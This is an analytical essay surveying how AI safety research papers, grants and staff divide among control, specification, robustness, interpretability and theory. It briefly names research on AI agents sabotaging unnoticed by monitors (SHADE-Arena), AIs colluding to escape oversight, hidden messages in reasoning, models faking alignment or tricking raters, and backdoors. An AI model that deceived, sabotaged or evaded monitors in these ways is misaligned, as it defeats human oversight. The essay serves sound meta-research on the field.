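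The 25% can shrink a great deal under the sorting rule from the censuses. Under that rule, we remove constrained reinforcement learning and scalable oversight from the 282 control labels and add three kinds of monitoring from other groups: watching a model's written reasoning, setting traps for misbehaving systems and checking systems after release. Control then has 232 labels, against 212 for defences against hostile inputs. This comparison understates robustness, because the safety list has no label for red-teaming, the larger robustness topic in the ten-venue census. But it shows that robustness's big lead in this collection comes from research on unusual conditions, not hostile ones.

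If control were defined even more loosely, to include the whole group for monitoring, detection and evaluation, it would have 841 labels, or 22% of the total, and would still come second to robustness. More than half of the added labels would be for benchmarks, risk assessments and audits, which measure systems but don't restrain them.

### Proof, theory and human values

These labels cover formal verification, for which the censuses have no topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use one label for both formal verification and error bounds, which are mathematical limits on how wrong a system can be. That label has 44 uses, about 1% of the total. Some proof-based work is probably under other labels, such as safety verification frameworks (57 uses), but work under that label needn't involve proof. These counts don't support the criticism that the field spends most of its effort on proving systems safe.

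The evidence on theory is less clear. Theoretical foundations account for 9% of the labels, while agent foundations account for under 2% of papers in the censuses. The likely reasons are that the collection includes preprints and draws on organisations such as MIRI, and that the group covers any mathematics of machine learning and agents, including work with little connection to MIRI's agenda. Decision theory and the formal theory of corrigibility are much closer to that agenda and together have 106 labels, or 3%. Theory is a small part of the field whether it is defined broadly or narrowly, but the conference figures may understate its share by a factor of two or more.

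Satisficing, in which an agent stops at a good-enough result, is harder to find. The nearest label, with 31 uses, is for the theory of bounded rationality, which studies how agents make decisions with limited time, memory or information. But the paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite for the matching risk is about how a learning system should divide limited memory, not about satisficing.

The labels do help assess the complaint that training serves users' tasks rather than human values. About 370 papers in the two collections address reward modelling. The model GPT-6 Luna scored only 27 of these as engaging seriously with the positions of the other field or with the tension between safety and ethics. More than 27 may be about values, since many of the rest may deal with values in their own terms. Still, judging by this count, most people who work on reward models seem to rarely argue with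 ethicists about whose preferences the models should learn.

The scores are uncertain. The two researchers' first judgements agreed only moderately with the model's (κ = 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is how far a paper combines the two fields). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

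### What earlier studies looked for

Older studies found little control research partly because few people yet called it that. Juric, Šandić and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, reported a sharp rise in publications after 2015. They considered value alignment the most important long-term topic, named explainability as another open problem and found a severe lack of work on concrete policies.

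A 2022 CSET study used a map of scientific papers, grouped by their citations, to look for clusters of research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It identified eight. This was a sensible way to follow those subjects, but it doesn't measure the amount of research on control, because CSET did not look for it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory later estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research, well above the share of under 1% in the conference censuses for the early 2020s. The Observatory covered many more kinds of publication, so a different definition of safety is only one possible reason for the gap. None of these studies can be combined with the recent censuses into a single trend line.

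### Robustness as a habit of testing

Researchers can study robustness as a topic, or they can test work on other topics against the worst case. For example, a careful researcher with a new way of training a chatbot would hire someone to try to break the result, even if the paper is not about robustness. Critics who want safety measures to hold up in practice should care about this kind of testing at least as much as about the number of robustness papers.

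About 467 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers design attacks, and 422 have red-teaming as their main topic. As a rough estimate, if nine in ten red-teaming papers design an attack, only about 87 of the other 1,760 papers do, or 5%. If only half of the red-teaming papers do, the share among the others rises to about 15%. Some researchers surely test their methods with attacks without saying so in the abstract, but attack-based testing seems to be more a speciality than a general practice.

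### Findings that hold under every definition

The best-supported result is that AI control is a small part of published safety research, both in the conference censuses and in the collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled. A broad definition of safety would probably make that share even smaller, unless cautious reinforcement learning also counted as control.

The two collections also show a shortage of evidence from real use. Their papers have 110 labels for real-world testing or monitoring after release, so at most about 3% of the papers have one. Silva and Oduro's 0.8% measures something slightly different, but both figures are very low.

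The definition of safety also affects the counts for interpretability and robustness. Interpretability is the largest single topic in the conference censuses but has only 14% of the labels in the collection built from organisations. Robustness is far ahead of control if it includes work on unfamiliar data and ordinary noise, but if it includes only work on hostile inputs, its lead depends on red-teaming. A critic who wants more work on robustness therefore needs to say which kind.

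## What funders have paid for

One person compiled the genealogy dataset in 2026. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations, with a source for each. Its 79 individual grants total about $764 million.

### How complete the genealogy dataset is

The dataset misses most of the recent grants. It has about $335 million from all funders from 2024 to mid-2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table of funders' giving that relies partly on guesswork, lists 226 grants worth about $400 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) alone. The dataset is therefore more useful as a list of prominent grants than as a total.

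Coverage is also uneven, because the compiler searched funders' and governments' own pages for recent years but relied more on retrospective accounts for the early ones. Some of the largest entries are announced budgets that may not have been spent, including £100 million for the UK government's AI safety taskforce. AI companies' spending on their own researchers is not included.

The compiler also assigned each grant to a topic, and a single assignment can change the main results. Field-building, which covers fellowships, training and new institutions, is the largest topic at $326.1 million, or 43% of the total. This includes about $125 million, at the dataset's exchange rate, for the UK taskforce. But the compiler put similar national institutes in Canada and Australia under evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do. Counting the UK taskforce there too would reduce field-building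 to about $201 million and raise evaluations from $97 million to about $222 million, making evaluations the largest topic.

### Government money and the interpretability gap

Governments have become major funders, but they probably gave less than philanthropists in 2025, although the dataset's compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset records about $339 million in government grants, nearly all from the last few years, and about $415 million in philanthropic grants since 2014. Coefficient Giving's $400 million in 2025 is more than all the government money in the dataset.

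Government funding is still growing. In September 2026, Canada and Germany agreed to provide 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is about US$219 million at the dataset's exchange rate, nearly two thirds of all the government money in the dataset.

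Interpretability has only $1.04 million in recorded grants, but the compiler used keywords to count 657 papers on it from 2025. Its number of papers per dollar is about 37 times the field's average. At the average rate, those papers would have needed about $38 million in grants.

Individual grants are a poor guide to who pays for a topic, so this finding doesn't show that interpretability is 37 times as neglected as other topics. Companies pay for much of the research, and a grant for an organisation's general support may fund interpretability without mentioning it. The grant figures also leave out the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

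### How one grant can distort a year

Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the increase came from one $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support. Without that grant, spending would have roughly doubled, to $13.2 million. If the grant were spread equally over the three years it covered, the 2017 total would be about $23 million.

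The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is hard to sort by topic. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that worked on safety but also on robots and systems that played video games. Counting the whole grant as alignment training would make specification look dominant that year, although nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of the money went to that work.

A single donor can also make funding rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. The FTX Future Fund made $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022. The cryptocurrency company behind it collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money.

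Funding still depends heavily on a few donors. Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the 2025 funding counted in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which forecasts that the organization will give about $1 billion in 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. But that forecast assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic go public, and Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' valuations. Safety groups that expand because of this forecast would be vulnerable, since a fall in AI share prices could cut their income just when competing AI companies were under pressure to spend less on safety.

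### Sorting the large programmes

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, ran an early grant round that divided about $7 million among 37 projects. These ranged from verifying software and learning human values to studying the effects of AI on jobs, so the round doesn't fit any single one of the three approaches. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. The total also includes about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, so adding that grant to the $7 million would count it twice.

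The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was worth $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to specify what safety meant for their system and provide evidence from tests, proof or both. The programme also welcomed work on monitoring and interpretability. It could therefore fund control, specification or robustness, and the total doesn't show how much went to each.

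Safeguarded AI, the British programme for proving that AI systems meet written requirements, is much easier to sort because its £59 million budget (about $74 million) is for formal specification and proof. The sorting rule would put it under "other", but that would hide the spending that critics complain about, so it needs a separate line here.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a broader programme called the Alignment Project. According to its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, the programme aims for AI that performs reliably in high-stakes settings and stays under human oversight and control. This aim includes both robustness and control. The programme began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and now has £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals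 and chose 60 projects.

Three of the 60 projects show how hard they are to sort:

- LawZero is building Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker's training is meant to keep it from pursuing goals of its own. This could count as scalable oversight, monitoring or interpretability.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and a system's memory could shape its behaviour. They describe their subject as both alignment and control.
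- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. It might help developers steer a model towards better aims, which would make it specification, but it could also be useful for ordinary machine learning.

The Alignment Project has both government and private funding. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropists also support the programme. OpenAI says projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so the number of projects on each topic would be a poor guide to how the money was divided.

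Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is easier to analyse because it describes 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million on the call over five months. It marked eight areas as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three others. The table applies the sorting rule to the call's descriptions of the areas.

| Class | Areas | Favourites | Examples |
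|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 | 2 | Testing safeguards against AIs that work together to escape oversight; finding hidden messages in models' written reasoning |
| Specification | 2 | 0 | Models that trick their human raters; removing dangerous knowledge |
| Robustness | 3 | 3 | Jailbreaks; hidden backdoors; alternatives to adversarial training |
| Interpretability | 7 | 2 | Practical uses of interpretability; estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals |
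| Other | 6 | 1 | Models that pretend to be aligned; why models generalise well or badly |

Several placements are debatable. For example, removing dangerous knowledge could count as control, and backdoor tests could count as alignment training. But under this sorting, five of the eight favourites are in robustness or control, and none are in specification. None of the 21 areas is formal verification. The call set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual work on risks and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence, so it didn't favour abstract research. It shows preferences and planned spending, not which applicants received the money.

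A third of the areas are in interpretability. If they received a third of the $40 million, they would get about $13 million, more than 12 times the interpretability funding in the genealogy dataset. This is another reason to distrust the dataset's low figure.

The largest new resilience programme is AI Resilience, run by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for critical systems, the safety of AI models, and research on how AI affects young people. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but that the foundation now considers this only part of the problem.

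This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and most of it would count as "other" under the sorting rule. Only the model-safety part could include control, specification or model robustness, and Zaremba doesn't say how much that part will receive.

Most of the money in the genealogy dataset also cannot be sorted. Field-building and grants without a research topic account for about $410 million, or 54% of the total. Evaluations, which the sorting rule classes as "other", account for another 13%. They include most of the projects listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for a fund supported by leading AI companies and philanthropists. The remaining third includes governance, such as $55 million to set up CSET, so at most about a quarter of the recorded money can be assigned to control, specification, robustness, interpretability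 or proof.

### Whether proof and control get too much money

Grants could favour AI control and theory even though few conference papers cover them, because much of that work appears elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI roughly $15 million between 2016 and 2020, some of which paid for engineering work. Safeguarded AI's budget is about five times as large. The two together make up less than 12% of the $764 million in the dataset.

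A much larger grant for theory came after the dataset ended. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an award to Resolution, a nonprofit established in June 2026. Resolution will receive $108 million and may receive another $52 million, depending on its hiring and computing needs. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Berger calls it Coefficient Giving's biggest technical safety grant yet. The $108 million would pay for more than 14 years of MIRI's work at the $7.5 million annual budget listed in the genealogy dataset.

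AI control has received less funding. The dataset records about $32 million for Redwood Research, the organisation most associated with control, between 2021 and 2023. But Redwood formalised its control agenda only in 2023, and about $27 million of that money came earlier, when it worked mainly on adversarial training and interpretability. Stan reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

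| Recipient or programme | Amount | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016–20 | About $15 million from Open Philanthropy | Theory, with some engineering |
| Safeguarded AI | $74 million budget | Formal specification and proof |
| Resolution, 2026 | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Theory, with experiments |
| Redwood, 2021–22 | About $27 million | Mostly robustness and interpretability |
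| Redwood, 2023 and 2026 | About $41 million | AI control |
| LawZero, 2026 | About $219 million | Monitoring and safer design |
| US defence programme on robustness (GARD) | $10 million, for 2024 only | Adversarial robustness |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Mixed |

On these figures, proof and theory have received at least $197 million and AI control about $41 million. Critics therefore have a better case that funders spend too much on proof and theory than that they spend too much on AI control. That case is also stronger than the paper counts suggest, since agent foundations makes up less than 2% of safety papers at conferences. But more than half of the $197 million is one grant to Resolution, which will spend part of it on experiments, computing and grants to other researchers.

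The comparison also depends heavily on whether LawZero counts as control. BetaKit describes LawZero's Scientist AI as a system that monitors and restrains other AI systems, which fits the definition of control. But LawZero also wants Scientist AI to be safe by design because it has few goals of its own, which is closer to specification. Counting LawZero as control would bring control's total to about $260 million, more than proof and theory would have even with Resolution's extra $52 million.

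Robustness receives little in dedicated grants for a field that makes up a quarter of safety papers. The $10 million for GARD, a US defence research programme on deceptive inputs, covers only one year and so understates the programme's full cost. A more important reason for the low total is that customers will pay for protection against attacks. The dataset records about $218 million of investment in four AI security start-ups: Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera. A bank will buy a filter that stops forged invoices from misleading its payments system, whereas theoretical work on superintelligence has no commercial market. Philanthropists who leave robustness to investors aren't necessarily neglecting it, though investors have less reason to fund defences against dangers that no customer has faced yet.

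The same reasoning is a case for funding theory. OpenAI argues that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore conceptual ideas that might matter if today's methods stop working. If companies already pay for most alignment training, grants that favour theory could balance the field as a whole. OpenAI has an interest in this division of labour, because it leaves research on the newest models to the companies that build them, but the argument holds for work that companies wouldn't fund themselves.

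Resolution responds to the complaint that theory is too slow by saying it expects AI systems to do much of the work. It thinks they are better suited to theory than to experiments because a proof is a clearer sign of success than a better experimental score. In its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, it claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", which is true only if the proof's assumptions describe real models. Resolution also believes that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, so its plan needs AI to speed up research that might otherwise take decades.

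These sums don't show that any subject is overfunded. Showing that would require estimating what another million dollars would achieve in each area, and funders can only use their judgement for this. Even if Resolution's full $160 million were paid in one year, it would be 16% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving may spend on AI safety in 2026. That could seem reasonable to someone who gives theory a small chance of very large benefits, but anyone who thinks proofs will never apply to general-purpose systems would object even to a tenth of the sum.

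### Who pays for conference papers

Grants explain little of the mix of topics at machine learning conferences. The three-conference census searched about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations and funders, and used a language model to check each match. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes small grants) in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

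Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are about 5% of the total. Only about 600 papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the list. The share with such a link has fallen as the field has grown, from five of nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Universities, general science grants and companies not on the list presumably paid for most of the rest.

These figures are minimums because the search covered only organisations on the compilers' list and could miss an acknowledgement deep in an appendix. Grants to training programmes also support papers whose authors may not name the original donor. Still, the gap is too wide for missed acknowledgements to explain all of it. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding red-teaming or alignment training, most of the conference papers on those subjects would probably still appear.

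## Where researchers work and what companies publish

Staff numbers come closest to measuring how much effort goes into each kind of research, but the published figures are rough estimates.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. An earlier post by the same author, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the numbers for 2022 at about 300 and 100.

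For the new estimate, the author listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent output, and made an intuitive guess at how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has about 70 organisations, including university research groups.

Growth since 2022 was probably slower than these totals suggest. In the post's tables, organisations founded by 2022 account for 386 of the technical FTEs and 294 of the others. If they had as many staff in 2022 as they do now, the field had about 680 people then, not 400. The true number was surely lower, because many of these organisations have grown, but part of the reported increase comes from a longer list and more generous guesses. For example, the discussion of the 2022 estimate includes a conservative figure of five researchers for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The 2025 list gives it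 25, and someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of those were relevant.

The largest technical category, with 190 FTEs, is for organisations that work on several subjects. Interpretability has 122, evaluations 100 and the safety of large language models 82. AI control and the monitoring of models' written reasoning together have only 15, and agent foundations, other theory and provable safety have 13. These small numbers are unreliable because the author put each organisation in a single category. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability, although the company also has a control team.

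Several commenters thought the technical total was too low. One was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. A university researcher pointed out that many academics work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers. Another commenter noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards, and reasoned that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The author replied that a change of method explained some of the revision, but agreed that the post really counts people at safety organisations.

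### Staff by agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each research agenda, which makes it more useful for comparing control, specification and robustness. The table applies the sorting rule to some of the review's agendas.

| Class | Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI control | 5–50 |
| Control | Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
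| Control | Safeguards | 100+ |
| Specification | Iterative alignment (adjusting a model by optimising its output) | 500+ |
| Specification | Synthetic data (using AI-generated examples for alignment) | 50–150 |
| Specification | Mild optimisation (satisficing instead of maximising) | 10–50 |
| Specification | Weak-to-strong generalisation (weaker models supervising stronger ones) | 2–20 |
| Specification | Tiling agents | 1–10 |
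| Robustness | Red-teaming | 100+ |
| Robustness | Defence against poisoned training data | 5–20 |
| Interpretability | Reverse engineering (working out what a model's parts compute) | 100–200 |
| Interpretability | Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts) | 50–100 |
| Other | Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |

Many of these ranges span a factor of ten, and the review's editors warn that the estimates are off by an unknown amount because they rely on public information. According to *Methodology*, the editors' account of how they made the review, the same people can appear under several agendas, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. In the discussion of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), someone suggested replacing one theory project's estimate of 1–10 with 2. The 2025 edition also contains clear mistakes. A reader from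 the company AE Studio reported that the titles of the three outputs listed for its approach matched none of its real work.

Some differences are too large for these problems to explain. The lowest figure for iterative alignment is ten times the highest for AI control. But the review says that the 500 work on iterative alignment only "in some sense", because they include the teams that finish commercial models before release. Critics describe this work as teaching models to do tasks the way users like. We can't tell from the estimate how many of the 500 would still have their jobs if safety were the only reason to employ them.

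Theory looks much larger by output than by staff. Eight of the review's nine theoretical agendas have staff estimates, which total between 14 and 73 people, or fewer if anyone is counted twice. The ninth, agent foundations, has no estimate. Those eight agendas have 55 papers and posts, while safeguards, with a staff of at least 100, have only six. Anyone who judged the field by its public writing would therefore overestimate how many people do theory. The conference censuses, in which safeguards far outnumber agent foundations, are probably closer to the actual division of labour.

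The ranges for how many people work on mild optimisation and guaranteed safe AI overlap, so we can't say that more people work on guaranteed safe AI. The review lists only four outputs on mild optimisation in a year and five on guaranteed safe AI. Unless a lot of the work is unpublished, both headcounts are probably nearer the bottom of their ranges.

The 2024 edition described a continuing turn towards control instead of alignment. This could easily be true even though AI control is small, since an agenda can grow quickly from a handful of people. That edition also used "control" more broadly, as one of its two main headings alongside "understanding". The 2025 edition replaced them with "black-box" and "white-box", which refer to whether researchers look inside the model. Comparing only the headings would suggest that control had nearly vanished, even though companies were setting up teams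 for it that year.

Arb Research, which produces the review, doesn't cover security or resilience, so we can't use its estimates to judge whether researchers neglect the societal resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Who writes the conference papers

In its search for safety organisations, the three-conference census counted both the papers each organisation led and all the papers with at least one of that organisation's researchers as an author.

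| Organisation | Papers it led |
|---|---|
| MATS | 48 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 42 |

| Organisation | Papers with any of its researchers |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 |
| OpenAI | 74 |
| Anthropic | 51 |

The companies do better on the broader count because their researchers often join or supervise projects that other people lead. The rules for choosing the leader also favoured MATS and Mila. A company got credit only if its own researchers led the work, but a training programme such as MATS could get credit for a paper that mentioned it only in the acknowledgements. The compilers also admit that they credited Mila with some papers that its members had only helped with. Because the rules were so uneven, the gap of six papers between MATS and DeepMind is too small to mean much.

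Even on the broader count, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in at most 232 papers, or about 10% of the total, so their choice of subjects has little direct effect on the shares of control, specification and robustness at these conferences. Their indirect effect may be much larger, because outside researchers study the companies' released models and use their published methods.

In 2026, 804 of the 954 safety papers the compilers could search had no known link to a safety organisation or funder on their list. If each took only a quarter of one person's year, they would represent about 200 FTEs, most probably missing from the estimate of 600. The quarter is a guess, but the result suggests the commenters were right to suspect an undercount. The missing people also work mainly on what these conferences publish, such as alignment training and attacks on models, so including them would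 shrink the already small shares of AI control and agent foundations.

### What three companies published up to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers that were on a company's website or had a first author who worked at one of the companies, and it gives each paper a single subject. The next table arranges those subjects by the sorting rule.

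| Class | Subjects | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |
| Specification | Human feedback (31), removing dangerous knowledge (2) | 33 |
| Robustness | Robustness | 10 |
| Interpretability | Interpretability | 19 |
| Other | Evaluations (9), power-seeking (3), honesty (3), safety by design (2), deliberately misaligned test models (1) | 18 |

Specification accounts for 41% of these papers and robustness for 13%, compared with 28% and 25% in the three-conference census. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on human feedback research with near-term benefits, such as RLHF, and to do less work on speculative methods such as debate between AI systems.

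The absence of control papers is less surprising given that Redwood Research had formalised its control agenda only in 2023. A subject can also have a count of zero even if people were working on it. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of interacting AI systems, although DeepMind had a team working on multi-agent games and had published a set of tests for cooperation between agents. DeepMind's papers fell outside the search rules, for example because their titles lacked the right keywords.

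Safety by design covers both guaranteed safe AI and agent foundations, and its two papers make up 2.5% of the total. What these companies published therefore gives almost no support to the complaint that researchers spend too much time on proof. Delaney and colleagues considered safety by design one of three subjects that companies had little incentive to take up, because it wouldn't make current models more useful or earn much public credit. They concluded that it might progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities.

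The robustness figure is the least certain. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies are especially likely to keep this research private, because describing a defence can help people get round it. If the three companies had held back 20 robustness papers and nothing else, robustness would have 30 of 100 papers and specification 33. Interpretability research is safer to publish, so its 24% may overstate its share of the work. Companies also hold back research that could help competitors, and some researchers don't bother to write up a result.

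### Research on AI in use

Critics who want researchers to study outcomes can draw on a larger survey, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

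Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly focused their research on alignment and testing before release, and less on problems that arise during use, such as bias. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight risky subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

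The 4% is easy to misread because it is a share of all papers on generative AI, most of which aren't about safety. Strauss and colleagues also report what share of the papers matching each subject count as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Together, these figures suggest that about one in six safety papers from the companies and universities deals with a subject on the list. That is much higher than 4%, but still modest for subjects that already lead to lawsuits.

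But a matching word doesn't show that the researchers studied a system in use. A paper that tests a chatbot on invented hospital cases would match, as would one on reward hacking in a simulated game. Strauss and colleagues got more direct evidence by asking two AI models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation. The models put the share that dealt substantively with systems after release at only 15% to 35%, although both left many papers unclassified. Silva and Oduro's 0.8% is much lower partly because they required evidence from a deployed system.

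Strauss and colleagues blame the shortage of outcome-focused research on commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about existential risk. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its product gives regulators and anyone suing it material to use. This disincentive explains the shortage better than a general preference for theory would, since universities do only slightly better and their researchers mostly lack the data. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to records of how their systems behave in use, with protection from legal liability. That would probably do more for outcome-focused research than persuading individual researchers to change subjects.

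### What companies don't publish

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. The 2025 *Shallow review* estimates that more than 100 people work on safeguards, which include such filters, and says that most of the big AI companies fund the work. The two sources cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that companies do far more control work than they publish, perhaps because publishing the details of a filter would make it easier to evade.

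Companies also publish some safety research in forms that these studies leave out. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the long reports that companies release with new models. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, OpenAI's system cards run to 60 pages and now contain much of its public safety work. Strauss and colleagues' database also lacks a usable record of the InstructGPT paper, one of the best-known papers on human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. All of OpenAI's papers in the database have fewer than 18,000 citations combined.

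Published output can fall while research continues. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and they note that it had also taken on developing Google's Gemini models. If companies stop publishing on some subjects sooner than others, each subject's share of published papers will change even if nobody changes jobs.

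Staff lists offer a partial check. The 2025 *Shallow review* puts safety teams at less than 5% of employees at the highest-ranked of five large companies and less than 1% at the lowest-ranked. These percentages are upper limits, but 3% of a company with 3,000 employees would be 90 people. By comparison, the field-growth list counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

### How company teams have changed

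Delaney and colleagues found no control papers from Anthropic or DeepMind up to July 2024. By November 2025, Anthropic had a control team and DeepMind had a group for loss of control. Anthropic researchers had also published SHADE-Arena, which tests whether AI agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. AI control therefore has more support inside companies than it did in 2024, and counts of control research that stop in that year are out of date.

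Interpretability changed direction too. DeepMind's team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, on practical tasks. It gave them lower priority and proposed a more pragmatic approach that starts from specific safety problems. Topic counts don't show this kind of change, because the old and new work both fall under interpretability.

OpenAI had teams for alignment, robustness, interpretability and oversight, and was planning one for misalignment. No team listed for these three companies has "formal verification" or "agent foundations" in its name. DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group is more theoretical, but most of the other teams train, test, monitor or examine existing models.

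These lists end in November 2025, so they can't show whether companies have since moved people from alignment to security or changed how they decide that a training run is safe. Such changes could quickly shift the balance. If a company with 40 safety researchers moved ten of them from alignment training to monitoring, a quarter of its safety effort would move from specification to control, even if it published no new papers.

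DeepMind also has a team working on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the work. The more they do, the less accurately headcount will measure effort, because two people running thousands of automated experiments would still count as two FTEs. The *Shallow review*'s figures for safety staff explicitly exclude AI systems. Each team's computing use might become a better measure, but companies would have to publish it.
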